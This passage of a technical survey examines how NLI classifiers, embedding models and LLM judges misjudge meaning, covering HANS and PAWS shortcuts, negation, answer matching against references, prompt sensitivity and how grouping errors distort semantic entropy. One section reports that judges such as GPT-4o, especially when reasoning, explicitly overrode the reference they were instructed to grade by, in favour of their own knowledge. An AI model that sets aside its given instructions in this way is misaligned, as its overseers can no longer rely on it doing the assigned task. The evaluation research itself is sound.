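For each shortcut, HANS has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while guessing would score 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

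The training data may explain these errors, since MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added examples from all the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's errors almost disappeared. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types left out of training. After training on most of the other types, BERT scored 100% on swaps but still 0% on passives.

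Newer training methods have only partly solved the problem for BERT-base. In *UNMASK* (2026), the model scored 9.5% on the lexical overlap failures after ordinary training and 54.3% after training designed to remove shortcuts, and scores varied widely between runs. DeBERTa judges trained on MNLI may have the same weakness, although their HANS scores could differ from BERT's.

Paraphrase models had a similar weakness. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They created some pairs by swapping words, which usually changed the meaning, and others by translating sentences into German and back, which usually preserved it. Five people judged each pair.

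A BERT model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora was right on 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Since 31.3% of those PAWS pairs were paraphrases, labeling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding about 12,000 PAWS examples to the training data raised the model's accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85.0% without lowering it on ordinary pairs. Models trained on the larger Wikipedia part of PAWS reached about 92% on that part. The failure therefore came mainly from training data with too few examples in which word order mattered. Bag-of-words models, which ignore word order, barely improved with the same examples.

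### Negation and other small changes

Negation remains difficult for some classifiers that score well on standard tests. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used a test whose creators took 500 pairs from each of several NLI datasets, added a negation to the premise, the hypothesis or both, and relabelled the results by hand. RoBERTa-large scored 90.6% on MNLI but 69.9% on the negated MNLI pairs, and 93.1% on SNLI but 56.0% on the negated SNLI pairs. It scored 90.7% on the original MNLI pairs that already contained a negation, but the negation in those pairs often has no effect on the label, so the weakness doesn't show up in the standard test. Further training on sentences with reversed meanings helped BERT but hardly changed RoBERTa-large's results on the pairs with added negations.

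Embedding models have a more consistent bias. They rate a sentence and its negation as too similar because the two share nearly all their words. In an example from Cao, people gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. One embedding model scored this pair at 0.82, but scored the first sentence and its negation at 0.94. In a similar case from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation, but 0.96 to a version with a harmless "very well" added.

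Cao also tested whether eight general-purpose embedding models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. They did so 77% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. A harder test combined negations with antonyms and offered three candidates. The average was 59%, against 33% for chance, and the best model, with seven billion parameters, reached 82%. Giving more weight to the vector dimensions that respond to negation raised the average by about 15 points after only 200 training examples. The vectors therefore contain some information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity underweights. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the embedding model itself, using sets of sentences that differ in negation or hedging.

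These errors matter for safety because a small edit can reverse an instruction. Frias audited a check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check approved all 15 faithful rewrites but also all 56 harmful ones, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Its sensitivity was therefore 1, its specificity 0 and its Youden's J 0. In the same audit, a widely available answer grader with a default threshold of 0.8 accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and its J was between 0.025 and 0.175.

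In Frias's tests, embeddings handled changes of quantity and changes from "must" to "should" worse than negations. They ranked these changes as closer to the original than most faithful rewrites, while their ranking of negations was only slightly worse than chance. This happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79–90% of the time. Their scores do reflect meaning, but in ordinary text the difference in wording outweighs it.

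Replacing the embedding model with an NLI classifier did not reliably help. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on one set of instructions but 0.53, close to chance, on a set written separately. The separate set had 40 items, and one annotator labelled the material, which all came from a single project. These results are strong evidence that this kind of check can fail badly, but they give little indication of how often it fails elsewhere.

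NLI classifiers can also be too strict about meanings that people infer from word choice. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that Larry did something more unusual than pressing the brake, while "Larry stopped the car" does not. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested such inferences on 188 pairs, and DeBERTa-v3-large labelled every one neutral. These labels are defensible because the suggestion is not a strict entailment, but they show that the classifier does not always follow the everyday standard it was supposed to learn from its training data.

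Research on paraphrase types tries to identify which changes models handle badly. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, breaks paraphrases down into specific linguistic changes and finds that even advanced models struggle to identify them. Training models on these types improved their detection of duplicate questions and plagiarism. Identifying the change between two sentences is harder than deciding whether they mean the same thing, so this result does not give a judge's error rate. Wahle's examples also show where a strict judge would reject paraphrases that people accept. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are nearly equivalent when both refer to the same animal, but the second does not entail the first.

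### Merges and splits in short answers

The predictions in this table are inferences from how the judges work and how they fail on other text. None of the shortcut tests used pairs of short answers to one question. HANS uses made-up sentences about actors and lawyers, PAWS uses whole sentences and questions, and Frias used instructions. Kuhn and colleagues did test short answers but reported overall accuracy without separating false merges from false splits.

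| Difference between the answers | Judge most at risk | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in another order | NLI classifiers, embeddings, BERTScore | False merge | "Germany beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat Germany" |
| One number or name | Embeddings, BERTScore | False merge | "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" |
| A negation that reverses the meaning | Embeddings, BERTScore | False merge | "It is safe" and "It is not safe" |
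| A negation that preserves the meaning | NLI classifiers | False split | "It failed" and "It did not succeed" |
| An added reason | NLI classifiers | False split, if the reason doesn't matter | "Paris" and "Paris, because the government sits there" |
| Few shared words | Embeddings | False split | "Paris" and "The City of Light" |

For NLI classifiers, the two-way test makes false splits more likely than false merges. Each answer serves once as the hypothesis, so a cue in either can affect the verdict. A word such as "never" can split the pair by pushing one direction towards contradiction, while a cue that pushes towards entailment must succeed in both directions to merge it. The two-way test also blocks many of the errors in HANS. A classifier may wrongly conclude that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced", but the overlap shortcut does not apply in reverse, because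 the longer sentence contains words that the shorter one lacks.

Swapped names are the exception, because "Germany beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat Germany" contain the same words and the shortcut predicts entailment in both directions. BERT scored 0% on such swaps in HANS. The reverse of each pair follows the same template, so a two-way test using that model would merge almost all of them. This kind of swap can occur in any answer that says who did what to whom, but not in one-word answers.

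Attaching the question to a short answer gives the answer its meaning, but it also makes a wrong answer look more like the right one. "What is the capital of France? Paris" and the same question followed by "London" share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 75%, which is about the same as the 72% Frias measured between instructions and their reversals. If the second answer is "The City of Light", a nickname for Paris, the overlap falls to six words out of nine, or 67%. A judge that relied only on shared words would therefore rate "London" as closer in meaning to "Paris" than "The City of Light" is.

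## Language models that compare an answer with a reference

A general language model has probably learned in training that "the City of Light" means Paris, so it can accept an answer that a judge relying on shared words would reject. But if the reference answer conflicts with its training, the model may grade by what it learned instead of by the reference.

### Matching an answer versus judging it

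A judge without a reference sees only the question and the response, and has to decide whether the response is correct. Chandak and colleagues point out that this can take almost as much knowledge as answering the question. In answer matching, the judge also sees the reference, so it can grade answers to questions it could not solve.

A physics question from MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of difficult exam questions, shows how a reference makes grading easier. The task is to find the total change in thermodynamic entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone. A model that compares this answer with the reference only has to detect that 2.89 is not zero. A judge without the reference has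 to account for the word "total", and will probably accept the answer if it makes the same mistake as Gemma.

Matching a response to a reference can be harder than checking the response directly. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a simple program can check a response for loops. But a correct response may look nothing like the reference, and even deciding whether two networks have the same structure can be hard. Answer matching works best when a question has one correct answer that people can phrase in many ways.

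Chandak and colleagues' prompt sets a one-way standard, much like Bulian and colleagues' relation. A response may be more specific than the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Numbers may differ by up to 1%. The prompt also instructs the judge to assess only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

### Agreement with rules and with people

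Chandak and colleagues first tested matchers on mathematics, where symbolic rules can decide whether two expressions are equal. They graded the responses of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. They compared each grader's verdicts with those of the rules, using *Scott's pi*. Pi has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement as if both graders passed answers at the average of their two rates, *m*, so p_e = m² + (1 − m)². Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because, for a given level of observed agreement, kappa rises as a grader's pass rate moves away from the true one. The two statistics are often close. For the grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*, pi is 0.735 and kappa is 0.738.

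On MATH, a small model with the reference answer graded much better than a large model without it. A Qwen3 matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached a pi of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 as a judge without the reference. Since about half of the responses were correct, these values imply wrong verdicts on roughly 1.5%, 1% and 14% of responses, respectively.

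Multiple choice did worse than either. When Qwen2.5-7B chose from a list of options, its results agreed with the rule-based grades of its free-form responses with a pi of 0.26, mostly because it picked the right option for problems it could not solve unaided. In a stricter version, the model saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, because the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, but pi was only 0.43. Researchers could not use such labels to test an uncertainty score, because they would need to know which individual answers were wrong.

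For subjects without such rules, Chandak and colleagues graded responses by hand on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, many of which make no sense without their answer options. The researchers had DeepSeek V3 rate how well each question would work on its own and used the ratings to narrow the set to about 5,500. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of four models. GPQA-Diamond has 198 very difficult science questions, and all four models answered every one.

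Two of the researchers, working independently with web search and calculators, then rated each item from 1 to 5 on whether the response matched the reference, whether the question was specific enough to answer without options, and whether it had only one correct answer. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question. The analysis includes only the questions that both researchers considered specific and uniquely answerable, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

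On both benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 and recent Llama models agreed with a human annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. A Qwen3 matcher with four billion parameters came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. Changing the matcher did not significantly change the tested models' rankings.

This is good evidence for answer matching on questions with one specific answer. It is much weaker evidence for other questions, because the filter removed those with several correct answers and left few from law, psychology and history. The annotators also graded against the reference, since many questions were too specialised for them to judge independently. The study therefore measures whether models match answers to the reference as people do, and a wrong reference would lead both models and people to grade incorrectly.

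*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on a wider range of material, including technical support questions, company documents and tables in PDF files. Three annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, and the best judges' kappa with the annotators was about 0.81. Newer models were not always better. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, reached 0.811, while the later GPT-4.1 reached 0.792.

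Han and colleagues also explain why correlation, a common way to validate judges, can hide a bias. In their illustration, a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. In their test, 36 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of them also had a kappa near or above the human level. The count of 27 depends on a rough cutoff, because Han and colleagues estimated the normal spread of human agreement from just three pairs of annotators.

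### When the reference contradicts the judge

In most of these tests the reference was correct, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge could often reach the right verdict anyway. To find out whether judges really follow the reference, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), PopQA (facts about people, places and works), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). The experiment had four steps:

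1. GPT-4o labelled each reference by type, such as person, place or number.
2. In a *random swap*, another answer of the same type from the same dataset replaced the reference. In a *plausible swap*, the replacement was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.
3. GPT-4o wrote one full answer that agreed with the original reference and another that agreed with the replacement.
4. Each judge graded both answers against both references.

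The researchers checked the labels, replacements and answers by hand. For the plausible swaps, they kept only replacements that none of their 13 judges considered correct. In one random swap, the question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the actor Bing Russell replaces the tiger Shere Khan. This gives four pairings:

| Reference | Answer names | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
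| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | pass |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | fail |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | pass |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | fail |

The instructions tell the judge to grade against the reference, so the correct verdict in the third row is a pass, even though the answer is false. Accuracy for each reference is the average over its two pairings, and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

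On SciQ, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o marked 86% of the answers that agreed with the replacement reference as wrong and 14.5% of those that contradicted it as correct. This gave it a sensitivity of 0.14, a specificity of 0.855 and a J of almost zero, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether an answer matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

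Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference. On NQ-Open, random swaps lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 by 30.4 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter version by 23.7. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help more. On SciQ, the score of the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of the version trained to reason fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

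Judges might have failed because the unusual task confused them, not because the reference conflicted with their knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism". On NQ-Open, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that judges can follow a changed reference when it matches their own answer.

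Two other results support the same conclusion. Judges lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than an obscure one. They also lost more accuracy on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts to make GPT-4o follow the reference. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost on SciQ with each:

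| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with replaced references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction reduced the loss, but most of it remained. Reasoning had opposite effects on the two kinds of swap. With reasoning, GPT-4o lost 66.2 points on random swaps, so its accuracy can't have been higher than 33.8%, well below guessing. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overridden the reference, for example by noting that Mowgli's enemy should be Shere Khan. On PopQA, however, reasoning reduced the loss on random swaps from 27.1 to 15.7 points.

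### How much absurd references exaggerate the risk

A judge that refuses to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy has broken its instructions, but it has also detected an error in the answer key. Few real keys contain errors this strange. The plausible swaps are closer to ordinary mistakes, and they lowered most judges' scores much less. GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and 8.4 on FreshQA, while GPT-5 lost 1.3 on SciQ and 0.3 on FreshQA.

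These figures apply to a key in which every reference is wrong. If 3% of a benchmark's references were wrong in plausible ways, a loss of 22 points on those items would add wrong verdicts on only about 0.7% of all answers. Some of these verdicts might even make the score more accurate, because a judge that fails an answer that repeats a mistake in the key is factually correct.

The test that used the judges' own answers as references gives another reason to expect less harm in ordinary use. On those questions, the original reference differed from the judge's own answer, as happens whenever a judge grades a question it can't answer. If judges overrode the reference every time this happened, they would have been less accurate with the original references than with their own answers, but the two accuracies were nearly the same. The judges may have had little confidence in their answers to these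 questions, or the answers may have been different wordings of the references, so the result does not rule out problems when a judge is confident and wrong.

The risk is greatest when a whole dataset conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Some datasets deliberately contain counterfactual answers to test whether a model follows the text it receives. Other questions have answers that vary by region or have changed since the judge was trained. A judge that ignores the reference could distort scores on such data by many points. A researcher can check for this by having the judge grade a few answers that repeat the reference, all of which it should mark correct.

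### Which way graders err

A false split here means failing an answer that agrees with the reference, and a false merge means passing one that does not. A grader lowers measured accuracy if it makes more false splits than false merges, and raises it if it makes more false merges. The next table separates the two errors in Lee and colleagues' results for plausible swaps on SciQ.

| Judge | False splits, correct reference | False merges, correct reference | False splits, replaced reference | False merges, replaced reference |
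|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 53.5% | 1.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 30.6% | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to reason | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.0% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

The columns for correct references matter most in everyday use. Three of the open models passed many plausible wrong answers even though the right answer was in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B passed more than half of them, although it had rejected the same answers when the researchers asked about them directly. Its accuracy fell only about nine points after the swap because it was already a poor grader, so a small loss is reassuring only if accuracy was high to begin with.

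These results look worse than those of Chandak and colleagues, who found that small recent models grade almost as well as people. The difference may come from the wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues used mistakes that models made naturally, while GPT-5 wrote the wrong answers here to be believable. One answers a question about what makes up Iceland with "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". Specificity therefore depends on how close the wrong answers are to the right one, and a judge tested on obvious mistakes may do much worse on subtle ones.

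The low rates of false splits probably overstate the judges' accuracy as well. GPT-4o wrote each matching answer from the reference, so the answer nearly always contained the reference's content. Real answers may leave out part of it. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* shows almost the opposite pattern, with 10.8% wrong failures and 0.9% wrong passes. The paper's questions came from people asking the Korean fire authorities about regulations, and the official replies cite and explain the relevant law. One question asks whether an open corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The official reply names two decrees and explains that the area is calculated from the centrelines of the structure. A strict judge could fail a response that gives the right ruling but omits some of this detail.

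Without a reference, judges tend to be lenient. When Chandak and colleagues examined the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when judging without one, more than 80% were wrong answers marked correct. Adding a reference greatly reduces this leniency in capable models, but a long reference can make them too strict. If a study changes its judge or moves from short references to long ones, measured accuracy may therefore change even if the tested model gives the same answers.

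### Rewording the judge's prompt

A verdict may also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Measuring this effect requires a baseline, because sampling or tiny numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model can change a judge's verdict even when the prompt is identical.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of the same instruction, and repeated the prompts unchanged as a baseline. They measured the effect of rewording as the drop in a judge's agreement with itself from identical prompts to reworded ones. When judging whether a statement is factually correct, Claude Haiku agreed with itself on 100% of identical prompts and 95.6% of reworded ones, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. The average drop on this task was 5.7 points.

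The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. A judge that flipped a coin would agree with itself half the time whether or not the wording changed, so the measured effect of rewording would be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku through an agent program instead of calling it directly. When rating the coherence of summaries, its agreement on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less stable. The researchers therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

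The effect of rewording also depends on the answer scale. Rewording caused an average loss of 18.1 points on the coherence task, where judges chose from five ratings. When the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Many of the changes were therefore small moves along the scale, which a yes-or-no matcher can't make.

None of the tasks in *JudgeSense* gives the judge a reference answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which judges score an answer's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. The study used an original prompt and four paraphrases, which human annotators rated as largely equivalent. When five judge models ran the same prompt five times at a temperature near zero, their verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance across more than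 two sets of verdicts, of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa for the correctness task was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, which rewording barely affected.

Human annotators were more consistent, reaching a kappa of 0.80 when they worked from the same reworded instructions over a mix of tasks. But a five-point scale makes the judges look worse than they would on a yes-or-no decision, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. The judge's temperature can matter as much as the wording. At a temperature of 0.7, repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39, so a researcher who compared wordings at that temperature without a baseline could mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

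Changes in wording can alter conclusions as well as individual scores. Subasic and colleagues used one judge to rank four models on 100 examples from SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension dataset. Between one wording and another, 43.3% of the models' positions changed. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. Models of similar quality can swap places after a few changed verdicts, so this result casts doubt on close rankings but doesn't show that large differences between models would disappear.

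Most users of answer matching need to know how often rewording changes a yes-or-no verdict when the judge has a short reference, and neither study measures exactly that. The effect is probably smaller than on a five-point scale, but it may grow when the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score on SciQ by 48.7 points with one widely used grading prompt and by 74.3 points with another. Those prompts differ in more than wording, so the comparison shows only that the choice of prompt can matter a great deal.

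The task a prompt gives the judge may matter more than the prompt's wording. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on pairs of database entries that might describe the same thing. When the prompt showed the models another system's verdict of "match" or "non-match" and asked how well the evidence supported it, the probability that a correct verdict scored higher than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. A value below 0.5 means that the judge tended to score incorrect verdicts higher. When the same models saw no verdict and judged whether the entries matched, the probability that a true match scored higher than a false one was 0.93–0.95 on medical terms and almost 1 on one set of entries with distinctive names. Researchers who use a second model to check a grader's verdicts should therefore have it grade the answers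 without seeing the first grades.

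## How wrong groupings change semantic entropy

When a judge groups sampled answers, a wrong verdict changes the sizes of the groups and can change which answers the judge compares next, whereas in grading it changes the mark of one answer. The effect on the entropy depends more on the kind of error than on the number of errors.

### From sampled answers to an entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. The calculation has three stages:

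1. *Sampling.* The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with only the random seed changing. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. They also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and graded that one.
2. *Grouping.* The first answer starts a group. The judge compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group. The answer joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.
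3. *Entropy.* Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives the probability of its meaning, p(c). Semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the groups.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get very small probabilities. To correct for this, researchers often use the average log-probability per token. The groups' totals can then add up to more than one, so Farquhar and colleagues divide each total by the sum of all the totals.

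The two papers' formulas also average differently. Kuhn and colleagues' formula takes the plain mean of −ln p(c) over the groups, so a group of one answer counts as much as a group of nine. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability and gives 0.33 nats. A single false split therefore inflates the entropy much more under the older formula.

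For commercial models that do not provide token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues proposed *discrete semantic entropy*, in which p(c) is the share of the samples that fall in group c. This version seems to lose little, since McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two methods gave the groups almost identical probabilities on average. The examples below use the discrete version.

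Comparing an answer with only the first member of a group assumes transitivity, but a judge's verdicts may not be transitive even when the meanings are. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing. The judge matches nine short ones with each other, but matches the tenth, a long one, with only four of the nine. If the long answer comes first, those four join its group, the other five form a second group, and the entropy is 0.693. If it comes later, the nine short answers stay together, and the entropy is 0 if the long answer matches the first short one and 0.325 if it doesn't.

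Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might depend on the order of comparison, but they noticed no problem when they inspected the outputs. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026), a study of when software can act on a model's answer without human review, always groups the samples in the order the model produced them. This makes comparisons between methods fair, but the groups could still depend on that order. Repeating the grouping in several random orders would show how much the order matters, and would take little compute because the model would not have to generate new answers.

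### Early results and later rankings

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of five datasets and six models, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Asking the model whether its own answer was true (0.698) and training a classifier on the model's internal states (0.687) worked about as well as ungrouped entropy. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old.

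Kuhn and colleagues had found a smaller advantage in 2023 with OPT, an even older model. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.828 and ungrouped entropy 0.802. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the scores were 0.767 and 0.753. When OPT's answer to a trivia question was wrong, its ten samples formed 3.89 groups on average, compared with 1.89 when it was right. Using only the number of groups to predict errors gave an AUROC of 0.79.

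McCabe and colleagues later compared eleven uncertainty measures on sentence-length answers from five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, and ranked them by how often each had the higher AUROC. Semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Predictive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, ranked third or fourth, reversing the order in the 2024 study. A ranking by wins does not show how large the differences were, and the two studies may have calculated predictive entropy differently. Even so, the figures of 0.790 and 0.691 are best read as results for particular models and settings, since grouping by meaning doesn't always bring an advantage that large.

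### Ten answers and an imperfect judge

If ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and independent errors must give nine correct verdicts in a row to put them all in one group. The probability of this is 0.95⁹, or 63%. In another 30% of cases, exactly one answer ends up alone, and the entropy is 0.325 nats instead of 0. The remaining 7% of groupings are worse. On average, the entropy is about 0.13 nats too high. The judge would need a sensitivity of 0.994 to group all ten answers correctly 95% of the time.

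Real samples often repeat the same wording, which makes errors rarer but larger. If a model answers "Paris" six times and "It's Paris" four times, an NLI classifier makes only one independent decision, because it always gives the same output for the same two texts. This decision is right 95% of the time. When it is wrong, all four copies of "It's Paris" are put in a separate group, and the entropy is 0.673.

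False merges can lower semantic entropy slightly or reduce it to zero. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five "KRAS G12C" and five "KRAS G12D", so the correct entropy is 0.693. If the judge puts one answer in the wrong group by chance, the groups have six and four members and the entropy falls only to 0.673. If the judge can't tell the two names apart, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0.

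| True meanings | Judge's error | Groups | Entropy | Correct entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Splits off one answer | 9 and 1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| One, in two wordings | Separates the wordings | 6 and 4 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Two, five answers each | Merges one answer by chance | 6 and 4 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Two, five answers each | Never sees the difference | 10 | 0 | 0.693 |

A judge's average specificity does not show which of these false merges it makes. A specificity of 0.95 could mean that the judge misjudges one pair in twenty at random on every question, which would barely change the scores. It could also mean that the judge detects every difference on most questions and none on a few. The model would then look certain on those few questions even though it was guessing. Embedding measures are prone to the second pattern because they give two names that differ by one letter a high similarity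 every time the pair occurs.

Small random grouping errors can leave AUROC almost unchanged because it depends only on how the questions rank. Suppose that every question the model gets right has ten answers with one meaning, for an entropy of zero, and every question it gets wrong has answers split five to five between two meanings, for an entropy of 0.693. With a perfect judge, the AUROC is 1. Random false splits raise the entropy of some questions in the first set to 0.325, but almost never to 0.693, so the AUROC stays close to 1. If the judge merges the two meanings on a fifth of the questions the model gets wrong, those questions tie at zero with the ones it gets right, and the AUROC falls to 0.90 with no other errors.

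A warning system also needs a threshold, and random splits matter more there. If the system warned users whenever the entropy was above zero, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 would cause false alarms on 37% of the questions in the first set. A threshold of 0.4 would avoid most of these alarms, but the system would also miss a real disagreement in which nine answers agree and one differs.

### What audits of groupings found

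Kuhn and colleagues' audit found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5% (95.3% in the paper's appendix) for single judgments of equivalence. If these figures were also the judge's sensitivities and its errors were independent, it would put ten equivalent answers in one group only 51% and 66% of the time. The group counts suggest that it did better. At a sensitivity of 0.955, ten answers with one meaning would form 1.34 groups on average. Correctly answered CoQA questions averaged 1.27 groups, and some of those groups probably reflected real differences in meaning. Repeated wordings may explain the gap, although the audit and the count used OPT models of different sizes.

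Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, checked complete groupings. They took 100 questions people had typed into a search engine, sampled ten answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B, and grouped the answers with a large DeBERTa classifier. Claude 4.5 assessed whether each group contained only one meaning and whether different groups had different meanings. The researchers reviewed these assessments by hand and report an accuracy of 94%. Reviewers who start from a model's assessments may miss errors it missed, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

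Most of the errors were false splits of refusals, in which the classifier separated long-winded statements such as "I am not sure, but..." that all conveyed the same lack of information. These splits may do little harm to error detection and could even help. A model that declines to answer in several ways has not answered correctly, and splitting its refusals keeps its entropy above zero.

The 94% figure describes an NLI classifier that Claude only checked, so it does not show how well a language model groups answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, cite Lamb and colleagues' paper but use a language model to group 16 samples per question and exclude refusals, which were the main source of error in the audit. Their groupings could be better or worse than 94%, and only a separate audit could show which.

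McCabe and colleagues compared all three kinds of judge with one human annotator. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of them. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers measured how often each method agreed with the annotator about whether two answers belonged together.

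| Grouping method | Agreement, questions with one meaning | Agreement, questions with several meanings |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, over five settings | 0.60–0.80 | 0.66–0.82 |

Where the annotator found only one meaning, every pair is equivalent, so the agreement equals the sensitivity of the finished grouping. Putting just 6 of 100 answers in a separate group lowers the agreement to 0.89, because each of the 6 is separated from 94 others. These figures are therefore not comparable with Kuhn and colleagues' accuracies, which concern individual decisions.

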